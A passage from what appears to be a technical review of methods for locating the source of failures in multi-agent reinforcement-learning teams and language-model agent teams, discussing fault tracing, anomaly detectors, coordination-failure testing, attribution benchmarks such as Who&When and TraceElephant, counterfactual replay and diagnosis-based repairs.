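4. Stop when the highest score is negligible or belongs to an agent already in the chain. The last agent reached is the suspected source.

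The method uses the same derivatives to draw a graph of how the fault spread. An arrow from one agent to another shows the average strength of the influence, the percentage of steps at which it was both strong and accelerating, and the time between the two detections. Each agent's node shows how long its policy remained unstable. To keep the graph readable, the method drops any of an agent's incoming arrows that score well below the strongest one.

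#### Agent 1 raises the alarm, but agent 3 is the source

In one example, five agents trained with Lowe and colleagues' algorithm had to spread out over landmarks. The researchers disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. At step 7 the method flagged agent 1. The remainders of agents 0 and 2 rose but stayed below their thresholds, and agent 3's changed comparatively little. Just before the alarm, agents 3, 2 and 0 all strongly influenced agent 1, according to the critic. The search correctly identified agent 3 as the source.

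Shefin and colleagues attribute the false alarm to agent 1's greater sensitivity. It probably also has a simpler cause. Their attack replaces an agent's action with a bad one, but J depends only on the agent's network and observation, so the attacked agent's remainder can't change until the bad action has altered what that agent observes.

The flagging stage would flag nothing in the failed delivery, because each robot's observation, and therefore its remainder, would be the same as in many successful episodes.

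#### How accurate is the method?

Shefin and colleagues tested the method on the landmark task, using 500 episodes with three agents and 500 with five, and on 100 episodes of a StarCraft battle with three agents. They used two training algorithms, MADDPG (Lowe and colleagues' algorithm) and HATRPO. HATRPO learns only the value of states, so they trained an extra critic on recorded episodes for the HATRPO teams.

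| Task | Algorithm | Source correct after flagging | False alarms corrected | Source correct after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
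| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

These figures come from the paper's table. The text gives correction rates of 70.8% to 76.9% for StarCraft. It also reports that tracing improved accuracy with MADDPG by 4.7 to 8.2 percentage points, while the table shows 2.9 to 4.7.

Flagging accounts for most of the correct diagnoses. The correction rates are also less impressive when compared with chance. After a false alarm in a team of three, only two suspects remain, so a random choice would be right half the time, and with five agents it would be right a quarter of the time. Tracing beats these rates by at most about 24 percentage points.

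For MADDPG on StarCraft, tracing raised accuracy from 84.0% to only 88.2%. Correcting 70.8% of all the wrong answers would have raised it to 95.3%, but the 70.8% correction rate covers only episodes in which a downstream agent set off the first alarm. Either most of the wrong answers came from other episodes or tracing also made some correct answers wrong, and the table doesn't show which.

#### Does the critic reflect real influence?

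Tracing works only if the critic's derivatives reflect how agents actually affect one another. Shefin and colleagues tested this with paired interventions. For each pair of agents, they forced agent j to take the same bad action at two moments, one when the critic indicated that j's influence on agent i was strong and accelerating, and one when it indicated that the influence was weak and not accelerating. They then counted how often the high-influence moment led to the worse result, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

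| Task | Algorithm | Longer instability | Greater loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7% | 48.4% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0% | 62.3% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3% | 51.2% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4% | 56.6% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 54.5% | 47.7% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 59.7% | 52.7% |

The critic predicts instability fairly well in the landmark task. In StarCraft it does little better than chance, and the 600 StarCraft pairs come from only 100 episodes. An influence graph of a StarCraft failure therefore deserves much less confidence than the 98.3% figure for finding the source suggests.

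Shefin and colleagues take the results for reward as evidence that their instability measure detects weaknesses that reward does not show. The results would also make sense if the instability often did the team no harm, because a policy can stay close to switching actions for many steps without ever making a harmful mistake.

The tracing score uses the sign of D but not the length of g, so a teammate with a tiny influence can outrank one with a large influence. If agent i's cost rises linearly with agent j's action, D is 0 and the method doesn't count j's influence, however steep the slope.

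#### One planted source and no rival

The method assumes that each failure has a single source, and Shefin and colleagues planted exactly one in their experiments. They leave other cases to future work. If the method flagged either robot in the corridor, it would then identify one of them as the source, although both are at fault.

They didn't compare the method with any other, arguing that earlier detectors look for anomalies and not for the agent that started the failure. But a simple alternative was available for these experiments. Because the attack replaces an agent's action, an investigator can look for the first agent whose action had a very low probability under its own policy. This needs only the recorded actions, in addition to the networks and observations that the flagging stage already uses. The check would miss a fault learned in training, because the bad action would then be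 the likely one. The experiments didn't include faults of this kind, which are the harder and more interesting case.

### Detectors for abnormal teammates

Agents can also watch one another. In the scheme that Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) describe in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent i has a recurrent network that predicts teammate j's next action from agent i's own observations. The teammate's normality score is the average over time of

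log [pᵢⱼ(aⱼ) / maxₐ pᵢⱼ(a)],

where pᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is the predicted probability of the action that agent j took. The score is 0 if the teammate always takes the most likely action and falls with each surprising one. Below a set threshold, agent i treats the teammate as compromised.

A common measure of such detectors is the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked episode as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. In two StarCraft battles, as well as a chase game and a foraging game, the AUC was between 0.979 and 1 when an attacker controlled one agent's actions, and between 0.873 and 0.999 when the attacker distorted that agent's observations. In a StarCraft battle with ten agents, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average, in episodes of up to 150 steps.

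The detector did worse against an attacker trained to evade it. In the foraging game, such an attacker did as much damage as an unrestricted one while the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents' observations have too little in common for them to predict one another, or because the task needs such exact coordination that a small deviation ruins it.

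The parcel team has the former problem. The carrier can't see the doors, so it can do no better than assign each report a probability of 0.5. A wrong report then scores log(0.5/0.5) = 0, the same as a correct one. The carrier would notice nothing unusual even if the scout began naming the closed door every time.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to continuous actions, such as the forces that a robot's motors apply. Each agent now predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ for its teammate's action a, and the score becomes

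z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ).

If the prediction is accurate, z has mean m = −d/2 and variance σ² = d/2, where d is the number of dimensions of the action. The detector keeps a running total of departures from this mean,

cₜ = max(0, cₜ₋₁ + (m − zₜ)/σ − w),

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The constant w stops ordinary variation from building up. For example, with d = 4 and w = 0.5, an action with z = −6 adds about 2.3 to the total. A second total catches actions that match the prediction suspiciously well.

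In four tasks, the detector's AUC against the most damaging attack was at least 0.993. It also worked when two agents were compromised at once. In the two tasks where the researchers tested this, the AUC was between 0.983 and 0.998, even though they counted a detection only if the detector flagged both agents. Scoring each agent separately therefore avoids assuming a single source.

The 2025 paper reports that in a task called World Comm, making one agent act at random reduced the team's average reward from 37.6 to 30.4. That is about two-thirds of the loss from the worst attack, yet the AUC for detecting the random agent was only 0.677. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection.

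These scores also don't show whether the detectors could locate the first fault. They measure how well the detectors distinguish the compromised agent's behaviour under attack from normal episodes, but they don't measure how often a healthy teammate reacting to that agent would set off an alarm first, as agent 1 did in the landmark task. Running these detectors and the method of Shefin and colleagues on the same episodes would show whether the tracing stage is worth adding.

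Performance also depends on the type of fault. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looked for faulty agents in teams of 25 and 100 simulated traffic lights that had learned to communicate. The method summarises each light's behaviour as a graph of the actions it takes in different traffic conditions, adds statistics about its communication, and ranks the lights by how much they stand out. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well this ranking separates faulty lights from healthy ones. The values are for the version that analyses both kinds of evidence together, averaged over teams in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the lights were faulty.

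| Fault | 25 lights | 100 lights |
|---|---|---|
| Light always shows the same phase | 0.592 | 0.905 |
| Faulty lights all aim for the same phase | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| Light receives inverted queue readings | 0.636 | 0.571 |
| Light receives noisy readings | 0.488 | 0.541 |

Ranking the lights by reward scored exactly 0.500 in every condition, which suggests that all the lights received the same reward. To decide how many lights to flag, the method used the true share of faulty ones, which an operator wouldn't know. In one condition with noisy readings, cutting communication with the flagged lights made the results significantly worse.

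### Searching for coordination failures

A detector that looks for abnormal agents will miss failures in which each agent behaves normally but their actions conflict. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices, not by any agent's inability to act well alone. Each agent takes the action its own value estimates favour, but together they fail to reach the shared goal.

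Their method, DisQ, searches for starting states that lead to such failures. It applies to agents trained with deep Q-learning. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same return, so DisQ adds up the differences between their highest estimates:

gap(s) = Σ |maxₐ Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − maxₐ Qⱼ(oⱼ, a)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of agents. The tester measures the gap in 25 starting states and sets a threshold at the 90th percentile. After that, the tester runs an episode only if its starting state has a gap above the threshold. Computing the gap requires one pass through each network and no simulation.

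The candidate states can come from random sampling or from a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 200 random layouts and picks the two that led to the lowest rewards. It mixes their positions and makes small random changes to produce 200 new layouts, then repeats.

Gross and colleagues gave each search a budget of 1,000 episodes and repeated it 25 times. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was among roughly the lowest 5% in random testing. The table shows the share of each search's episodes that failed. The agents either shared one network or had separate ones.

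| Task | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Speaker and listener, shared network | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Landmarks, 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard against zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

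DisQ can greatly reduce the simulation needed to find failures. When the speaker and listener had separate networks, the genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. The average reward in the selected episodes was 57.0% lower than in random testing. The paper's summary of its results gives the largest reduction as 36.2%, but that is the figure for the shared network.

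The method doesn't help in every setting. With three agents and a shared network in the landmark task, it made the genetic search much worse. In the zombie game with a shared network, 85.4% of failures had no gap above the threshold at any step. With two agents and separate networks in the landmark task, 59.5% of failures developed a gap only after the episode had begun, so a test of the starting state would miss it.

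Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a low reward doesn't show whether the agents failed to coordinate or one of them played poorly. To check, they counted collisions between the two agents in the landmark task. With separate networks, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other episodes. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%. Visible coordination problems were therefore more common in the low-reward episodes, but a failure that DisQ finds may still be one agent's fault.

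A gap also doesn't reliably indicate a conflict between the agents' choices. Suppose a scout always reports an open left door correctly but reports an open right door correctly only 80% of the time. When the right door is open, the scout should estimate the team's chance of success at 0.8, while the carrier, which hasn't yet heard the report, should estimate it at 0.9. The gap of 0.1 comes from their different information. In the corridor, two robots with the same network and mirror-image views would produce identical estimates, so the gap would be 0 and DisQ would skip the episode in which they block each other.

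Changing the agents' partners would test for a joint fault more directly. If each corridor robot gets past a robot that waits, but the two fail together, the fault is in the combination. In the parcel team, the carrier would never fail with a perfect scout, but the scout would still cause one failure in ten with any carrier that follows reports, so the fault is in the scout. The test depends on choosing partners that use the intended code, so the engineer must first decide what a report is supposed to mean.

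## Locating faults in teams of language-model agents

Language models now also work in teams. Typically, an orchestrator plans the work, one agent searches the web, another writes code, and they exchange messages until one gives a final answer. Usually only one agent acts at a time. Their actions are text, so an investigator can read the whole record of a failed run, which is impossible when neural-network policies exchange lists of numbers.

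Text also makes alternatives harder to define. The carrier could go left, go right or wait, but an agent that wrote a bad message could have written almost anything else. Someone has to write a replacement before testing what it would have changed. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several small corrections to a step, and the method reruns the rest of the task with each one. The step counts as a cause if at least one correction leads to success. Trying more corrections can therefore only add causes, and a correction that gave away the final answer could make almost any step look like a cause.

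Running a task again is expensive because one run can take dozens of calls to a language model. The replies also vary between runs. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that a commercially hosted model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the provider is processing. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed did reproduce its replies exactly. Tools are another obstacle because an agent may carry out real actions during a replay, such as issuing a refund.

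### Two definitions of the step at fault

Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, defines the decisive step as the earliest mistaken action whose correction would have turned failure into success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t\* = min { t : Ω(T≤ₜ ⊕ T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(T≤ₜ) }.

Here T≤ₜ is the record up to step t, C(T≤ₜ) is the set of feasible ways to continue it, ⊕ joins the record to a continuation, and Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

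In the failed delivery, the scout is at fault under the first definition, because a correct report would have sent the carrier to the open door. Under the second, the answer depends on what counts as feasible. If the carrier always follows its policy, the parcel is lost as soon as the scout says "left", so the scout is at fault. If the carrier could take any action, it could still go right, so failure becomes inevitable only when the carrier moves, and the carrier is at fault.

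This ambiguity matters more for language models because they sample their words at random, and almost every reply has some probability. If a carrier disobeyed one report in a thousand, success would still be feasible after the scout's error, so the carrier would be at fault under a strict reading.

The second definition also goes wrong when failure is inevitable from the start. Suppose the right door is open and the carrier ignores reports and always goes left. Every continuation fails from step 1 onwards, so the formula selects the scout, even if its report was correct. The first definition selects the carrier.

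In practice, Chen and colleagues soften their definition by considering each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses it, they blame the checker, because the team could have recovered until then. The carrier has no such job, so under this rule the scout is at fault. *CoLFA* (2026) describes a rule for handoffs from another benchmark, LongRCA. The fault lies with the instruction if it already contains the decisive error, and with the recipient if it wrongly departs from the instruction or adds a new decisive error. Like any judgement of fault, both rules rely on a standard for what each agent should do.

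### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems on tasks that involve web browsing and general reasoning. Experts labelled each run with the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation. An algorithm assembled the team in 126 of the runs, and people designed it by hand in the other 58. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average length of 8.7 steps for runs by the algorithm-assembled teams and 51.6 for runs by the hand-designed ones.

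The benchmark came with three methods, all of which ask a language model to judge the record:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole record and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the decisive error.
- **Binary search:** the model chooses the half of the record that contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

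The best scores in the original experiments were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Results varied with the method and the kind of team, as *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows with figures for the language model GPT-4o.

| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Agent, hand-designed teams | Step, assembled teams | Step, hand-designed teams |
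|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole run at once works best for identifying the agent at fault, but in the shorter runs it identifies the faulty step less often than random guessing does.

Later methods have improved considerably on these scores. Wang and colleagues' DCFA found the right step in up to 53.2% of runs by assembled teams and 24.1% of runs by hand-designed ones. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported the best step accuracy in its comparison on both parts of the benchmark, but the faulty step remained much harder to find than the faulty agent for every method.

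Specialized methods can also improve fault-finding without a bigger model. *AgenTracer* trained a model with 8 billion parameters to trace failures, and it beat much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores the steps without generating text. It found the faulty step more accurately than language-model judges and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. The score includes a correction for a step's position in the run, so part of the method's success may depend on where errors tend to occur in this benchmark.

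### What fuller records add

Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the prompts and messages they received. If the parcel team's record showed only that the scout said "left", nobody could tell whether the scout had seen the right door open and misreported it or had received a wrong picture from its camera. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably locate the fault from outputs alone.

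Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains complete records of 220 failed runs. Each record includes every agent's input and output, its tool results, and a description of the system with its code. The runs come from one system that assembles a team for each task, one with a fixed team, and a single programming agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. Chen and colleagues had a GPT-4o judge examine the full records, then withheld parts of them.

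| Record available to the judge | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system description | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Because the runs and the judge stay the same, this is good evidence that missing inputs explain part of the poor performance on Who&When. Even with complete records, the judge missed the decisive step in 70% of failures. Early errors were especially hard to find. In the system with the fixed team, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until later steps fail, whereas a late error often leaves visible evidence.

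TraceElephant also lets an investigator rerun the systems. In one method, the judge proposes up to three suspected steps and writes down what the agent should have done at each. The method replays the run to each suspected step, changes the agent's input to steer it away from the error, and examines the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a difference of about seven runs. The method doesn't run the task to completion because Chen and colleagues found that many runs fail even after a correction. It can therefore show that a correction improves the team's behaviour for a few steps, but not that the original error caused the failure.

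### Causal inference over logs

Ma and colleagues try to recover causes from the records without running the team again. To find the responsible agent, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a graph with an arrow from one step to another whenever the second uses the first one's output.
2. Reverse every arrow to obtain what they call the performance causal graph.
3. Estimate each agent's Shapley value, φⱼ, by sampling.
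4. Simulate the result if agent j had performed normally, and compute the score φⱼ × (Yⱼ − Y) × I.

Here Y is the actual result, Yⱼ is the simulated one, and I is an indicator that is apparently 1 if the simulated result is good enough to count as a success and 0 otherwise. An agent scores highly if it matters to the team and better work from it would have made the task succeed.

To find the step that caused the failure, the method describes each step by its technical difficulty, interactions with other agents, timing and content quality. It then uses statistical tests to check for dependencies between steps that remain after accounting for the task and the team's settings. From these dependencies it builds a causal graph and estimates each step's effect on the failure. It also simulates an ideal version of each step, then combines the simulation result and the estimated effect with a measure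 of confidence.

It found the right step in 36.2% of runs by assembled teams, compared with 25.5% for the best of the original methods, and in 18.2% of runs by hand-designed teams, compared with 7.0%. It found the right agent in 48.5% of runs by assembled teams, less than the 54.3% for reading everything at once. Ma and colleagues set aside 80% of the benchmark for training and 10% for validation, which would leave only about 18 failures for testing.

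The reversed arrows are hard to justify. Ma and colleagues explain them with the example of an agent that collects bad data and causes a later agent's analysis to fail, but there causation runs in the same direction as the data. Reversing the arrow in the parcel task would make the carrier's move a cause of the scout's report. Step accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points without the reversal, so the reversal does help the method find the labelled steps. It may help by leading the search back from symptoms to earlier errors, which doesn't require the arrows to represent causes.

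### Dependency graphs with local checks

DCFA also builds a graph, but it relies on a language model's judgement at each stage and needs no training:

1. The model lists possible errors in the record, including minor ones, with a reason for each.
2. It draws an arrow from step p to a later step q if it judges that q would not have happened without p and that p was enough to bring q about.
3. Using the graph, the whole record and the correct answer, it picks a first suspect.
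4. It writes a corrected version of every step.
5. For each step i, the method joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i. A language model predicts the final answer that this mixed record would produce, and another network measures the answer's similarity S(i) to the correct one.
6. Starting from the first suspect, the method moves forwards and backwards along the arrows, each time to the neighbour with the largest positive value of ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).
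7. The model chooses the decisive error from the steps collected on the way.

If several errors together caused the failure and no single correction would have prevented it, DCFA looks for the error whose correction helps most. In one failed run, a team had to find the missing character in code written in Unlambda, a deliberately obscure programming language. At step 8, the browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, and at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on. At step 12, an assistant invented a solution from those definitions. The team answered "k", but the correct answer was a backtick. DCFA initially flagged step 9 but finally selected step 12.

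Wang and colleagues tested the method on Who&When with six language models. Its average step accuracy was 44.8% for assembled teams and 20.7% for hand-designed ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the strongest earlier method they tested. For assembled teams, most of the improvement came from the graph. The local checks in steps 4 to 7 added an average of 1.9 percentage points for assembled teams and 3.5 for hand-designed ones, but increased the time per failure from about 32 seconds to 300. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

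The parcel task shows a problem with the local checks. If we correct only the scout's report, the later steps stay as they were, so in the mixed record the scout says "right" and the carrier still goes left. The delivery still fails, so the scout's ΔS is 0. If we also correct the carrier's move, the delivery succeeds and the carrier is credited with the whole improvement. Taken literally, the check therefore points to the carrier, which followed its instructions. DCFA could still name the scout, because the first suspect remains a candidate, but the check would count as evidence against this correct answer.

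### A counterfactual test or a guess?

DCFA's conclusion that correcting step 9 would not have made the Unlambda run succeed is a language model's prediction, and no agent actually acted on a corrected step 9. The prediction may well be right, since a good model has learned a lot about how similar agents behave. It also takes far less computation than running the team again, but it still needs to be checked.

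*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which an investigator restores the team to the moment in question, changes only what the explanation names, and lets the agents continue. Alternatively, the investigator can predict the result with less work, using a method validated on failures where the change was actually made. High accuracy on Who&When doesn't provide this validation, because people assigned its labels after the failures had occurred.

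A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, has more reliable labels because the cause of each failure is known. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the cases in which the error turns success into failure. This produced 12,326 failures. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and a single inserted error cannot represent a failure that several agents produced together. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these failures also have more than one acceptable answer.

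Shah's method applies the intervention to the failed run itself. It keeps everything before step k, has the agent decide again at that step, and lets the run continue, repeating this many times to measure how often the run still fails. In the parcel task, 90% of reruns succeed when the scout reports again, but none succeed when the carrier moves again, because it still receives the message "left".

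This procedure needs a further rule, because rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it. If the scout greeted the carrier before making its report, rerunning the greeting would also lead to success 90% of the time, although the greeting is irrelevant. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which rerunning has a statistically clear effect, which is the report. This rule also handles the carrier that disobeys one report in a thousand, because detecting an effect that small would take thousands of reruns. So far, Shah has validated the method only on small artificial models with known causes.

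An executed test can still mislead if the restored state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each state, started with the same seed, always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position too made every copy match the original. The final score was the same in all cases, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. A fixed program chose the actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much such differences affect language models.

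Even from a perfectly restored state, a new run usually samples new replies from the agents, so repeated runs show how often a correction would work, not what it would have done in the original run. That success rate is usually more useful for deciding what to repair.

### When the right verdict is "unknown"

These methods all start with a failure and identify what caused it. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) instead asks whether a team broke one of its rules for sharing information, and what evidence would establish that. The rules cover four mechanisms: delivering information to the agents that need it, deciding which reports to accept and how much weight to give them, keeping shared information up to date, and carrying out decisions correctly.

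For each mechanism, Han specifies what counts as a violation and which records can prove it. The verdict is "supported" if the violation occurs in every run that fits the available records, "ruled out" if it occurs in none of them, and "unknown" if it occurs in only some. Removing records can change "supported" or "ruled out" to "unknown", but it can never change one of them to the other.

In one test, a team had to choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports supported BETA with a weight of 2 each. Two copies of the same news story supported DELTA with a weight of 3 each, but the rule was to count copies only once, so BETA should have won by 4 to 3. The step that admits evidence counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by 6 to 4. The team still answered BETA, because the agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication. An investigation of only failed runs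 would have missed this fault. Similarly, the parcel team could deliver the parcel despite two faults if the scout named the wrong door and the carrier disobeyed.

To establish when a mechanism was really broken, Han freezes a run just before the mechanism acts and continues it three ways: unchanged, with the mechanism broken, and with it restored. All three continuations start with the same reports, so a difference between them can't come from what the agents wrote earlier, though later replies can still vary.

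Han ran 288 such comparisons, 72 for each mechanism. When the rule for admitting evidence was broken, the team still gave the right answer in 43 of 72 cases. Many of the wrong answers occurred because agents reached the limit on reply length, and raising the limit increased the number of right answers to 58. Breaking any of the other three mechanisms always led to failure, but only because the tasks offered no other way to reach the right answer. The results show that a correct outcome can hide a violation, but not how often this happens in practice.

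Han then asked a language model to find the broken mechanism. The model found it in 26% of cases when given only the agents' public outputs and in 63% when also given internal records. When Han removed decisive records so that the right verdict was "unknown", the model still gave a definite answer in 576 of 768 cases. Putting the definitions and rules of evidence in the prompt reduced this to 53 of 533. However, with this prompt the model gave a usable answer in only 78% of all cases, too few to meet the study's requirement for drawing a conclusion.

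The improvement also did not fully carry over to a system that Han had not built. Removing irrelevant records should not change a verdict. With the improved prompt, the verdict stayed the same in all 287 usable pairs from Han's own tasks, but in only 13 of 28 pairs from the other system.

Han's standard of evidence is hard to meet with existing records. It confirmed no violations in 156 multi-agent runs from TraceElephant. The verdict was unknown for 147 runs, and the records for the other 9 ruled out only one narrow kind of delivery failure. TraceElephant's annotators nevertheless named a responsible component and step for every failed run. These results are compatible because Han looks for violations of specific rules, while many failures come from an agent's bad reasoning. Still, a benchmark label can look more certain than the underlying records justify.

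### How far do experts agree?

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that there is often no single correct step to blame for a failure. They had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three experts marked only 16.2% of the marked steps, while 56.1% were marked by just one. One reason is that experts can differ over the right strategy. If an agent starts by writing code, an expert who expected it to search the web first will see an error where another sees a reasonable choice.

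In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts marked them and score a language model by how well its own ranking matches. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 for hand-designed teams, compared with 0.13 for random rankings, and 0.79 for assembled teams, compared with 0.31. They conclude that language models seemed bad at locating faults because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

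That conclusion is too strong. Ranking several plausible steps is easier than finding the decisive one, so success at ranking doesn't explain away the failure to find the decisive step. The TraceElephant results also suggest that missing inputs are another cause of this failure.

Some of the disagreement probably arose because In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on how to judge a run. Chen and colleagues gave theirs a definition, and first-round agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators who sorted software engineering failures into defined categories reached 0.929 on a similar scale. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that a clear standard removes some of the disagreement. A definition may not remove all of it, because people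 can read its terms differently, as with "inevitable" in the parcel task.

### Do repairs based on a diagnosis work?

A diagnosis should help someone fix the team, whether or not it matches the experts' label. Ma and colleagues tested whether their method's diagnoses did so on 50 failed runs. The method identified a fault, such as an ambiguity in the browsing agent's instruction. GPT-4o then rewrote the faulty part, for example by changing a search for "Oscar-winning films" to one for "2023 Oscar-winning films", and the agents ran again from that step.

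| Cause of failure | No repair | Random change | Repair based on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12.5% | 15.2% | 35.4% |
| Tool | 18.2% | 21.3% | 40.2% |
| All | 15.4% | 18.3% | 37.8% |

Some runs apparently succeeded without any repair, presumably because the agents replied differently the second time, so the comparison with unrepaired runs is essential. The diagnosed repairs did much better than both unrepaired reruns and random changes, but they failed to rescue more than 60% of the runs. The random changes were also a weak comparison because they weren't attempts to fix anything. A more demanding test would have GPT-4o make an equally careful repair at a different plausible step. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from the rewriting rather than from locating the fault.

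A repair can also make a failed run succeed without fixing the fault. In the failed delivery, an engineer could change the carrier's policy so that it goes right when it receives the message "left". The parcel would then arrive in that episode, but the carrier would always go right, which succeeds only half the time. A repair therefore has to be tested on new tasks as well as on the run that prompted it.
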